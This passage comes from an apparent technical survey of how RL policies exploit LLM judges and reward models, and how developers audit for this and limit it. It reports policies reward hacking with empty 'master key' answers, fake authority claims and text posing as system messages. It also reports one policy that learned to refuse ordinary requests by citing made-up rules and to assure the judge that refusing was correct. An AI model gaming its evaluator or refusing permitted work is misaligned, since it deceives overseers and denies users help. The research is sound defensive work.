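| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training, so every judge helped. But training with the most accurate judge produced the worst policy, while the least accurate judge produced the second best. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many scores near the ends of the scale, which left little difference between the responses in a group. A developer can check for this before training by scoring several groups of responses and looking at the spread of scores within each group.

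These results come from one policy and one set of training conditions, and GPT-4o supplied both the probes' training labels and the final scores. *QUBRIC* (2026) found that the choice of judge mattered less. It trained three policies, one each with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a proprietary frontier model as judge, and their quality was comparable. The paper's explanation is that a judge has to apply a given rubric reliably and tell responses apart, but gains little from general capability beyond that.

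### Reasoning judges and a deceived gold judge

The most thorough study of judges under training is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale published in March 2026. They had a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores.

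The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. They learned this by distillation, which means training on the gold judge's own written reasoning, and then by GRPO with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold score and $\hat{s}$ the judge's. A judge that was off by 3 points earned 0.89. Finally, Liu and colleagues trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

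Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum training score of 9, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty did not help at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and giving the judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt did not help either.

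With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to decline ordinary requests by citing made-up rules, and to add text assuring the judge that declining was correct. It did this consistently in the 100 or so outputs they inspected. The gold judge gave such outputs high marks, so the rising scores weren't evidence that the reasoning judges had prevented reward hacking. The gold judge's instructions already told it to look for answers written to win a high score, and it still missed this pattern after the researchers rewrote the instructions to target it.

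The deception also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so a real improvement of this size would be very surprising. The policies based on Qwen models scored much lower, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

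Pairwise judges produced the same pattern. Training with the non-reasoning judge led to ordinary reward hacking, and training with the reasoning judge led to another deceptive policy, which scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. The researchers ran only a few of these experiments because pairwise training is so slow.

Agreement on a fixed test set would not have predicted any of this. Liu and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give:

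| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Hacking continued |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Hacking continued |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The judge with rubrics agreed most closely with the gold judge, but policies still exploited it. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored less than a point apart on the test but had opposite results in training. A fixed test set contains answers from other models that were not optimized for this judge, whereas training pushes the policy toward answers the judge gets wrong.

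More reasoning seemed to help. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning of three lengths, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict. The policies trained with the shortest reasoning showed the most severe hacking, and those trained with the longest had the highest gold scores. Some of the gain from the longest reasoning must come from deceiving the gold judge, since it assigned those scores. The difference between short and medium reasoning is better evidence, because the researchers report no such deception there. Reasoning alone was not enough, because an untuned Qwen3-4B judge quickly gave its policies higher scores while their gold scores barely improved. Running the reasoning judges also took as many GPUs as training the policy.

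Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. Their results could also be explained by shared weaknesses. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn its weaknesses, so the same outputs fool both and the gold score rises. Their design cannot separate these explanations, because the same model was used to train the judge and to do the final evaluation. Inherited weaknesses can't fully explain the results, since GPT-4.1 was fooled even though it had not been used to train any judge. Still, a gold judge that has been used to train the training judge is no longer an independent check, so a developer who distils from one strong model should use a different one for evaluation.

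In this study, the training score, the gold score and a public benchmark all rose together. Reading the outputs revealed the problem, and a few dozen would have been enough because the Llama policy behaved the same way in almost all of them.

### Biases towards length, position and family

Some of a judge's errors are consistent preferences, which a model can learn to satisfy during training. The best known is a preference for longer answers. On AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two answers, a policy trained with OnlineRubrics won 55.0% of comparisons before a correction for length and 30.4% after it. Arena-Hard has a similar correction for style, which covers length and formatting. In the results that Liu and colleagues reproduce, it cut the creative writing score of one open model, OpenThinker2-32B, from 35.3% to 4.2%. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a correction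 may also remove credit for real quality, but gaps this large show that presentation can strongly affect a judge's verdict.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the order of the answers while training their judge, and found that this greatly reduced its bias towards one position in pairwise comparisons. When they used the judge to supply rewards, they also ran each comparison in both orders and gave an answer half a point for each order in which it won. To limit the number of judge calls, they compared each sampled answer with one reference answer from the policy. This takes 16 calls for a group of eight, against 56 for comparing every pair in both orders.

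Judges also favour their own writing, and that of related models, even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, so they knew which ones each answer had failed. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as passed when the answer was their own. On HealthBench, where criteria are more subjective, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites further evidence that judges prefer models that behave like them, so using a judge from a different developer does not guarantee independence.

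If a judge gives the same bonus to everything a related policy writes, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. If the bonus varies within a group, it does harm by giving higher rewards to the responses that sound most like the judge. The bonus also distorts comparisons between models, so the gold judge should come from a different family than the policy and the training judge. Liu and colleagues avoided a Qwen gold judge for this reason, though distillation made their training judges resemble the gold judge anyway.

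### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

Most systems treat the rubric writer and the judge as separate models, so the writer never learns which criteria the judge can apply. Xu and colleagues' system, Rubric-ARM (unrelated to *Rubric Armor*), trains them together on recorded preferences between two answers. The writer produces a rubric from the prompt alone, and the judge uses it to pick an answer. Both models get a reward of 1 if the pick matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't, and the judge gets a further reward for addressing every criterion in turn.

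Updating the judge and the rubric writer at the same time would be unstable, because each would be learning from a model that keeps changing. Rubric-ARM therefore alternates between them. It first holds the writer fixed, saves one rubric per prompt and trains the judge on those rubrics. It then holds the judge fixed and trains the writer. The judge goes first because an unreliable judge gives the writer a noisy signal. Starting with the writer lowered average accuracy across the test sets from 74.8% to 72.4%.

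Both models have 8 billion parameters. The same approach without reinforcement learning reached 70.1%, and an untrained model of that size reached 58.9% when prompted to write the rubric and judge with it. In one test case, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. Two other trained judges failed to reject an answer about armed conflict, with one choosing it and the other reaching no decision. Rubric-ARM's rubric required the answer to be about thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly.

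The system also trained better policies. With GRPO, it raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tests of instruction following and general preference from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for RM-R1, a judge that reasons without this joint training. On AlpacaEval, its lead over RM-R1 was 3.0 points before correcting for length and 2.1 after, so longer answers don't explain most of the advantage. But Xu and colleagues did not track a gold score over a long training run, and high accuracy on recorded pairs proved misleading in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

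The rubric writer can earn this reward with a rubric that checks for the wrong thing. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which trains a rubric writer against a fixed judge with a similar reward, points out that telling two given answers apart is a different goal from being faithful to the task. Suppose people preferred one reply about the feverish baby for its medical advice, and that reply also had more headings. A rubric that asks for headings would pick the right reply and earn the writer full reward, but a policy trained on that rubric would learn to add headings.

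## Testing the evaluator for loopholes before training

A judge can agree well with experts on ordinary answers and still accept an answer with no substance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only short phrases that announce a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these phrases correct, even though it had a reference answer to compare them with.

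Developers can look for loopholes in the judge before training. They list kinds of empty or manipulative responses, then measure how often the judge accepts each kind and how often the starting policy produces it. They then fix the judge and test it again.

### Empty answers that judges accept

Zhao and colleagues tested ten responses with no content, which they call "master keys". Four were blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were generic openers in four languages. The researchers submitted each key as the answer to every question in five test sets, three of maths and two of general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and the key, and should have rejected every key.

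| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any key and test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

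These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and some newer ones do much better. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two Qwen models from 2026 with 14 kinds of exploit, using one example of each. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each one on at most 1.5% of maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B almost always rejected 13 of them but accepted the other, a bare symbol, on 84.7% of problems, so a judge that passes most tests can still have a serious loophole.

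Some obvious remedies proved unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts, the average false-positive rate fell to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Larger judges were not always safer, since the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models resisted the keys better than the 32- and 72-billion-parameter ones. Hiding the question from the judge cut the 72-billion-parameter model's rate from 87.6% to zero on school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the general reasoning sets. Hiding the question makes little sense for an essay or a medical reply, because the judge has no reference answer to compare the response with.

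### Training the judge on empty answers

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates what the question asks for. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as incorrect answers, added them to the original set, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined data. None of the ten test keys appeared among the new examples.

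The repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the keys 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. A judge fine-tuned from the same model on the original 160,000 answers already averaged 1.1%, so much of the improvement came from ordinary judge training. The fragments helped most with the worst case, which was 11.5% without them.

There was little sign that training on so many negative examples made the judge too strict. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, against 0.91 without the fragments, and its accuracy on a difficult public test of judges rose from 82.5% to 84.4%. The fix covers text at the start of a solution, and Zhao and colleagues do not establish whether judges also overrate phrases that tend to come near the end, such as remarks about having checked the work.

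### Which loophole a policy exploits first

A high false-positive rate does no harm if the policy never writes the response in question. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the judge's false-positive rate with the policy's propensity, the share of its responses that show a given pattern. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, the pattern's exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

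A pattern's expected number of rewards per step at the start of training is the number of responses per step times its propensity (how often the policy produces it) times its false-positive rate (how often the judge accepts it). With 256 responses per step, a pattern with a propensity of 2% and a false-positive rate of 61% earns $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 = 3.1$ rewards per step. Another pattern, with a propensity of 1% and a false-positive rate of 90%, earns 2.3. The policy should exploit the first pattern first, even though the second has a higher false-positive rate.

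Lyu and colleagues tested this with a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems whose answers are whole numbers. The policy initially produced the 14 kinds of exploit in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with exploits. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a kind's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled the judges. They then trained with GRPO for 300 steps, using only the judge's verdict as the reward.

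The policy exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs, which involved seven judges. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified that pattern in 6 runs, and propensity alone in 2. The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three fine-tuned policies.

Six further runs, each with its own starting policy, provide a sharper test. Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns in each, chosen so that exposure favoured one pattern while either propensity or the false-positive rate favoured the other. They recorded their predictions before training. Each row pair below covers two runs:

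| Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Yes |
| Claim of correctness without any working | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | No |
| Bare symbol | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Yes |
| Generic opener | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | No |
| Claim of correctness without any working | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Yes |
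| Text posing as a system message | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | No |

The worked example above uses the shares planted for the first pair, 2% and 1%. After fine-tuning, the policy produced the second pattern less often than planned, so the real gap in exposure was wider than the example assumes.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at about step 280 divided by the exposure. For the first pair, this formula predicts a start near step 80, and exploitation actually began at steps 60 and 50.

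The false-positive rate alone is a good guide for a developer who only wants to know which patterns are dangerous. Lyu and colleagues compared exploited with unexploited patterns in 24 of the runs. The exploited pattern had the higher false-positive rate in 93.7% of comparisons and the higher exposure in 97.4%. Propensity matters more for deciding what to repair first. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had without the rule.

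In two other runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy found another one only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case, and 20 steps later in the other. Fixing one loophole therefore delays exploitation only briefly if the policy can find others about as easily.

Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs in the table, the other pattern had taken over by step 300. Once most responses in a group use one exploit, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can score above the group's average. Developers should therefore also repair patterns with a very high false-positive rate, even if their exposure is modest.

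### Why hard prompts are riskier

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern took hold, even at exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO's normalisation offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

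$$\sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

where the 7 and 8 come from estimating the standard deviation from a sample of eight. The judges that were easiest to fool accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems, for an advantage of 1.9, and about 64% on easy ones, for an advantage of 0.7. An accepted exploit is worth much more when honest attempts usually fail.

Whether training encourages a pattern also depends on how well the policy's average response scores. On easy problems, a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time scores slightly worse than the policy's ordinary answers, so training tends to discourage it. On hard problems, the same pattern scores three times as well as an ordinary answer. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

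These experiments used one small policy, short runs and planted exploits, and the judges only had to compare answers with a known number. Three control runs without planted exploits showed no exploitation, so we can infer little from these results about how often loopholes emerge naturally, although the collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported shows that they can emerge this way.

### Running an audit

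The two studies suggest a practical order of work:

1. Collect examples of each kind of exploit: blank answers, generic openers, gibberish, bare claims of correctness, and text that poses as an instruction to the judge.
2. Submit each example to the judge on several hundred prompts, with the same instructions and settings as in training. Test exact wordings, because in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues the false-positive rate of one wording could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.
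3. Sample the starting policy and count how often each pattern appears. Lyu and colleagues took 16 responses to each of 250 prompts, about 5% of the number in one training run.
4. Multiply the two rates and repair the judge, beginning with the patterns that have the highest exposure. The repair can be further training, as above, or a program that rejects the pattern outright.
5. Test the repaired judge with new wordings. A phrase similar in meaning to one of the master keys still fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of school maths problems.

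If a pattern appears in none of the 4,000 responses, its exposure is probably below 0.2. Such a pattern is unlikely to take hold, since none in the main runs did so with an exposure below 1.92. That threshold comes from a small maths policy and may differ elsewhere.

If the evaluator uses a rubric, the second step should count only the criteria that require some content, because an empty reply correctly earns credit on criteria that only require avoiding faults. The third step should include prompts on which the policy scores badly, because a wrongly accepted reply would raise its score the most there.

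### Searching for responses that a reward model misjudges

A list of known exploits leaves out any that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers have automated the search for new exploits in reward models, then retrained the models on what they found.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) present REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide a search for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores. To find the first kind, REFORM starts from a policy trained on people's preferences. At each word, it takes the policy's five most probable continuations and chooses the one that the reward model scores lowest, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. The response should still be good, because a good policy was likely to choose each word. To find the second kind, REFORM starts from a policy trained on flipped preferences and chooses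 the continuation that scores highest.

REFORM generates new responses for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. It keeps those that reverse the ranking, adds them to the data with the correct ranking, and trains a new reward model from scratch. On one safety dataset, this added about 4,300 pairs to the original 42,537.

The researchers then altered good test responses by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. On average the new reward models held up better, although they did slightly worse on capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but both drops are within the margin of error for 512 test pairs. Retraining from scratch was essential, because fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs reduced its accuracy on the second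 dataset to 51.5%, barely above chance.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the generated responses keep their quality. One published example, presented as a good response with an unfairly low score, is a garbled, misspelled refusal to suggest a harmless shampoo prank. The low score was arguably correct, and training the reward model on such examples teaches it to reward worse writing. Checking some of the new pairs by hand would catch this, and Pathmanathan and Huang note that their method allows for such checks.

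Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning for the search. They train an adversarial policy to produce responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Its reward is

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. The policy gets this reward only if the target scores the response above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and a much lower reward otherwise. The second model stands in for a human who would notice that the response is bad.

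The attack worked on three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark at the time. An attack counts as a success here if the target prefers the adversarial response and the checker prefers an ordinary one:

| Target | Human checkers | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

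One of the three target reward models gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one target rarely worked on the others, so a list of exploits from one reward model is a poor test of another. The 24% in the table may mean that the same responses also fooled Llama 405B.

Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary response beats an adversarial one to its training data, then retraining it from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that policies could be trained safely for longer. The process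 took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, probably because the pairs were too similar to one another.

The method can't find responses that both reward models overrate. This is a serious gap because reward models trained on similar preferences probably both overrate long, polished responses. An adversarial policy may also find flaws that ordinary training would never reach. Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the optimal number of steps, and many of its responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. In the terms of Lyu and colleagues, the adversary finds responses that the evaluator accepts, but this doesn't measure the real policy's propensity to write them.

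### Audits of long, free-form answers

When a judge accepts an empty response, the mistake is easy to see. In a long medical reply or an essay, the exploit is usually mixed with real content, so no single verdict is plainly wrong. Developers can still test for a known exploit by comparing the judge's scores for two versions of the same answer that differ only in whether they contain the exploit.

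*HARVE* (2026) provides RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 response pairs for testing whether an evaluator has loopholes. In each pair, the second response matches the good one in length, structure and tone but has one flaw, such as invented authority, a missing step in the reasoning or the removal of a necessary caveat. An evaluator therefore can't pass by preferring the shorter or tidier response. Of the pairs, 784 come from professional fields such as law and compliance.

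Subtle biases are common in reward models and judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons designed to expose known biases. For vague answers and for jargon, they disagreed more than half the time.

The CHERRL experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that exposure also matters in open-ended tasks. The policy never adopted two of the planted biases, probably because they were too rare in its output. But the exposure formula doesn't account for how often a feature accompanies good responses, which also seemed to affect when hacking began. Nobody has yet tested whether exposure predicts the first exploit in long answers when the judge's biases are natural rather than planted.

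The larger difficulty is knowing what to test for. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five strong reward models and found that the familiar biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite years of work on them. It also found new biases, including a preference for the style of particular models. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose biases and refine them. This method rediscovered known biases and found that a leading open reward model often favoured redundant spacing and made-up content.

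Other methods start from the evaluator's scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of responses, then edited the responses to check which explanations held. This left six likely exploits, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning against such exploits improved three reward models on RewardHackBench while largely preserving their general accuracy. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li et al., OpenAI, 2026) trained a model to describe what a reward model favours in a readable rubric. A developer could search the rubric for unintended criteria.

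All these methods look for a feature that somebody can describe, but some exploits have no such feature. For example, Wang's judges accepted maths solutions that were fluent but wrong. Other exploits are too rare before training to measure. The Llama model that learned to refuse requests by citing made-up rules probably almost never did this before training, so an audit would have given that strategy an exposure close to zero.

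## Limiting how far the policy can exploit a fixed score

An audit misses some loopholes, so developers also try to limit how much a policy can gain from the ones that remain. They can do this by changing how strongly the score influences the policy or how they combine several scores into one, neither of which requires new criteria or preference data.

### KL penalties and early stopping

With a KL penalty, training maximises

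$$E[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. At the exact optimum, each response's probability changes in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. Take the padded reply about the feverish baby that scored 0.9 and the accurate one that scored 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the padded reply becomes about 20 times as likely relative to the accurate one. With $\beta = 1$, it becomes only 1.35 times as likely. But a reply that deserved its lead of 0.3 would gain by the same factors, so the penalty holds back real improvement as much as exploitation.

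The effect of raising the weight $\beta$ varies between experiments. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a small policy against a single reward model that was itself trained on labels of which 25% were wrong. They had to raise the weight to 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which significantly reduced quality. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that over two passes through their data, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the training score but raised the policy's win rate against the starting model. Liu and colleagues saw no benefit at any of the four weights they tried. The weights are not directly comparable because the reward scales differ, so a developer has to tune $\beta$ for each evaluator.

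Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the best measured quality, without changing the objective. In *Rubric Dropout*'s medical run, the gold score on HealthBench-Hard fell from a peak of 31.2% near step 240 to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. Stopping at the peak would have preserved three points of quality and avoided more than half of the computation. However, the developer needs a gold judge or some other signal to find the peak, and stopping there can't raise it. A more elaborate remedy is worth the extra effort only if it raises the peak or makes quality less sensitive to when training stops.

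### Flattening high scores

A reward model's highest scores are often its least reliable, so Fu and colleagues reduce the reward for pushing a score ever higher. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the policy's response with a reference response from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the new response to the reference. A response that ties with the reference gets 0.5. Scoring one point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, but going from three points above to four adds only 0.03. The method can average over several references, but one worked about as well as ten.

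Fu and colleagues tested PAR on Gemma2-2B, a small model from 2024, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second model, called the critic, to predict rewards, and uses its predictions in place of a group average. After one pass through about 33,000 prompts, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval:

| Reward | Win rate, corrected for length | Average length |
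|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to a moving range | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping may have failed because the clipped range was one standard deviation either side of a running average, so it could rise along with the scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling on the reward did reduce hacking. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also found that clipping could help but needed careful tuning, because a tight limit prevented the policy from learning from its better responses.

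When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate declined with simple rescaling but stayed fairly stable with PAR. PAR hardly changed the quality of the best checkpoint, so its main benefit is a longer period in which the developer can safely stop training. PAR also flattens the reward rather late. The reward model's preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts well up to a preference of about 0.8 and less well beyond it. At 0.8, the slope of the sigmoid is still 64% of its maximum, so training still pushes the policy considerably toward higher scores.

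The benefit was smaller with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped score and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, the unshaped score did slightly better than PAR, at 84% compared with 81%. Fu and colleagues think much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising the critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

GRPO's normalisation also partly undoes PAR's flattening of high scores. Suppose three responses lead the reference by 3 points and a fourth leads it by 4. PAR turns these leads into scores of 0.95 and 0.98, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the four advantages are the same as without PAR. In a group with more than two different scores, PAR still shrinks the gaps at the top relative to the others. Rubric scores are already bounded, so PAR helps less with them than with reward model scores.

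### Removing length from the reward

When a developer knows which feature the policy exploits, they can target it directly. The simplest way to discourage padding is to subtract $\alpha L(y)$ from the reward, where $L(y)$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer tunes. This penalizes a needed warning as much as filler of the same length.

Chen and colleagues instead separate length from quality while training the reward model. Their model, ODIN, has two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. The sum of the two must predict which response people preferred. A further term in the training loss separates them:

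$$\big|\text{corr}(r^Q, L)\big| - \text{corr}(r^L, L)$$

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The policy then trains on $r^Q$ alone.

Comparing win rates alone would have favoured long answers, so Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared their quality at equal lengths. ODIN did better than the length penalty with two training algorithms. It also did better than an ordinary reward model combined with clipping and penalties, even though the researchers spent more computation tuning that combination.

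In tests by Fu and colleagues, ODIN's policy had a win rate of 0.0% and wrote the longest answers of any method, about four times as long as the starting model's. A likely reason is that ODIN removes the correlation between quality score and length only in the answers it learns from. Training then moves the policy towards answers unlike those, where the quality score may again rise with length.

Zero correlation can also be the wrong target. If replies that tell parents when to seek emergency care tend to be longer than those that don't, removing all correlation with length may remove some of the credit for that advice. The method also works only with features that a program can measure. Length is easy to measure, but flattery or a false air of authority is much harder.

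### Combining several reward models

Several reward models trained separately on the same data will make partly different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five that differed only in their random seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{lowest}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

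The third formula subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with a weight $\lambda$. The table works through an invented example with three reward models and $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Self-praising, fools one model | 8, 1, 3 | 4 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Padded, fools all three | 5, 6, 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |

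Taking the mean lets one model's large error outweigh the other two scores, so the self-praising reply ranks above the accurate one. The two cautious formulas correct this, but all three formulas rank the padded reply first because every model scores it too high.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses and 25% of the labels wrong, Coste and colleagues saw overoptimisation when they used the mean, but not with either cautious formula. In reinforcement learning, the cautious formulas reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it.

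These experiments suited ensembles unusually well because the researchers took the labels from a gold reward model and flipped a quarter of them at random. Random mistakes in the labels lead different reward models to different errors, which an ensemble can cancel out. People's mistakes are less random, because many people prefer the same longer or tidier answers.

### Averaging the weights

Running five reward models costs about five times as much as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the models' internal parameters instead of their scores:

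$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ stands for all the parameters of model $i$. The result is a single reward model. Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense, but it works for models that all started from the same pretrained model. To make them differ, Ramé and colleagues varied the training settings, the order of the data and the checkpoint from which each model started.

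Ramé and colleagues tested WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models, on summaries of Reddit posts. A policy trained with six averaged models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single model. WARM with six models also did better than averaging the scores of two models, as did WARM with two models, which is the fairer comparison. They argue that each model memorises different wrong labels, and that averaging parameters reduces the effect of this memorisation more than averaging scores. The same large model judged these comparisons and supplied the preference labels, so the results measure agreement with that model more than human preference.

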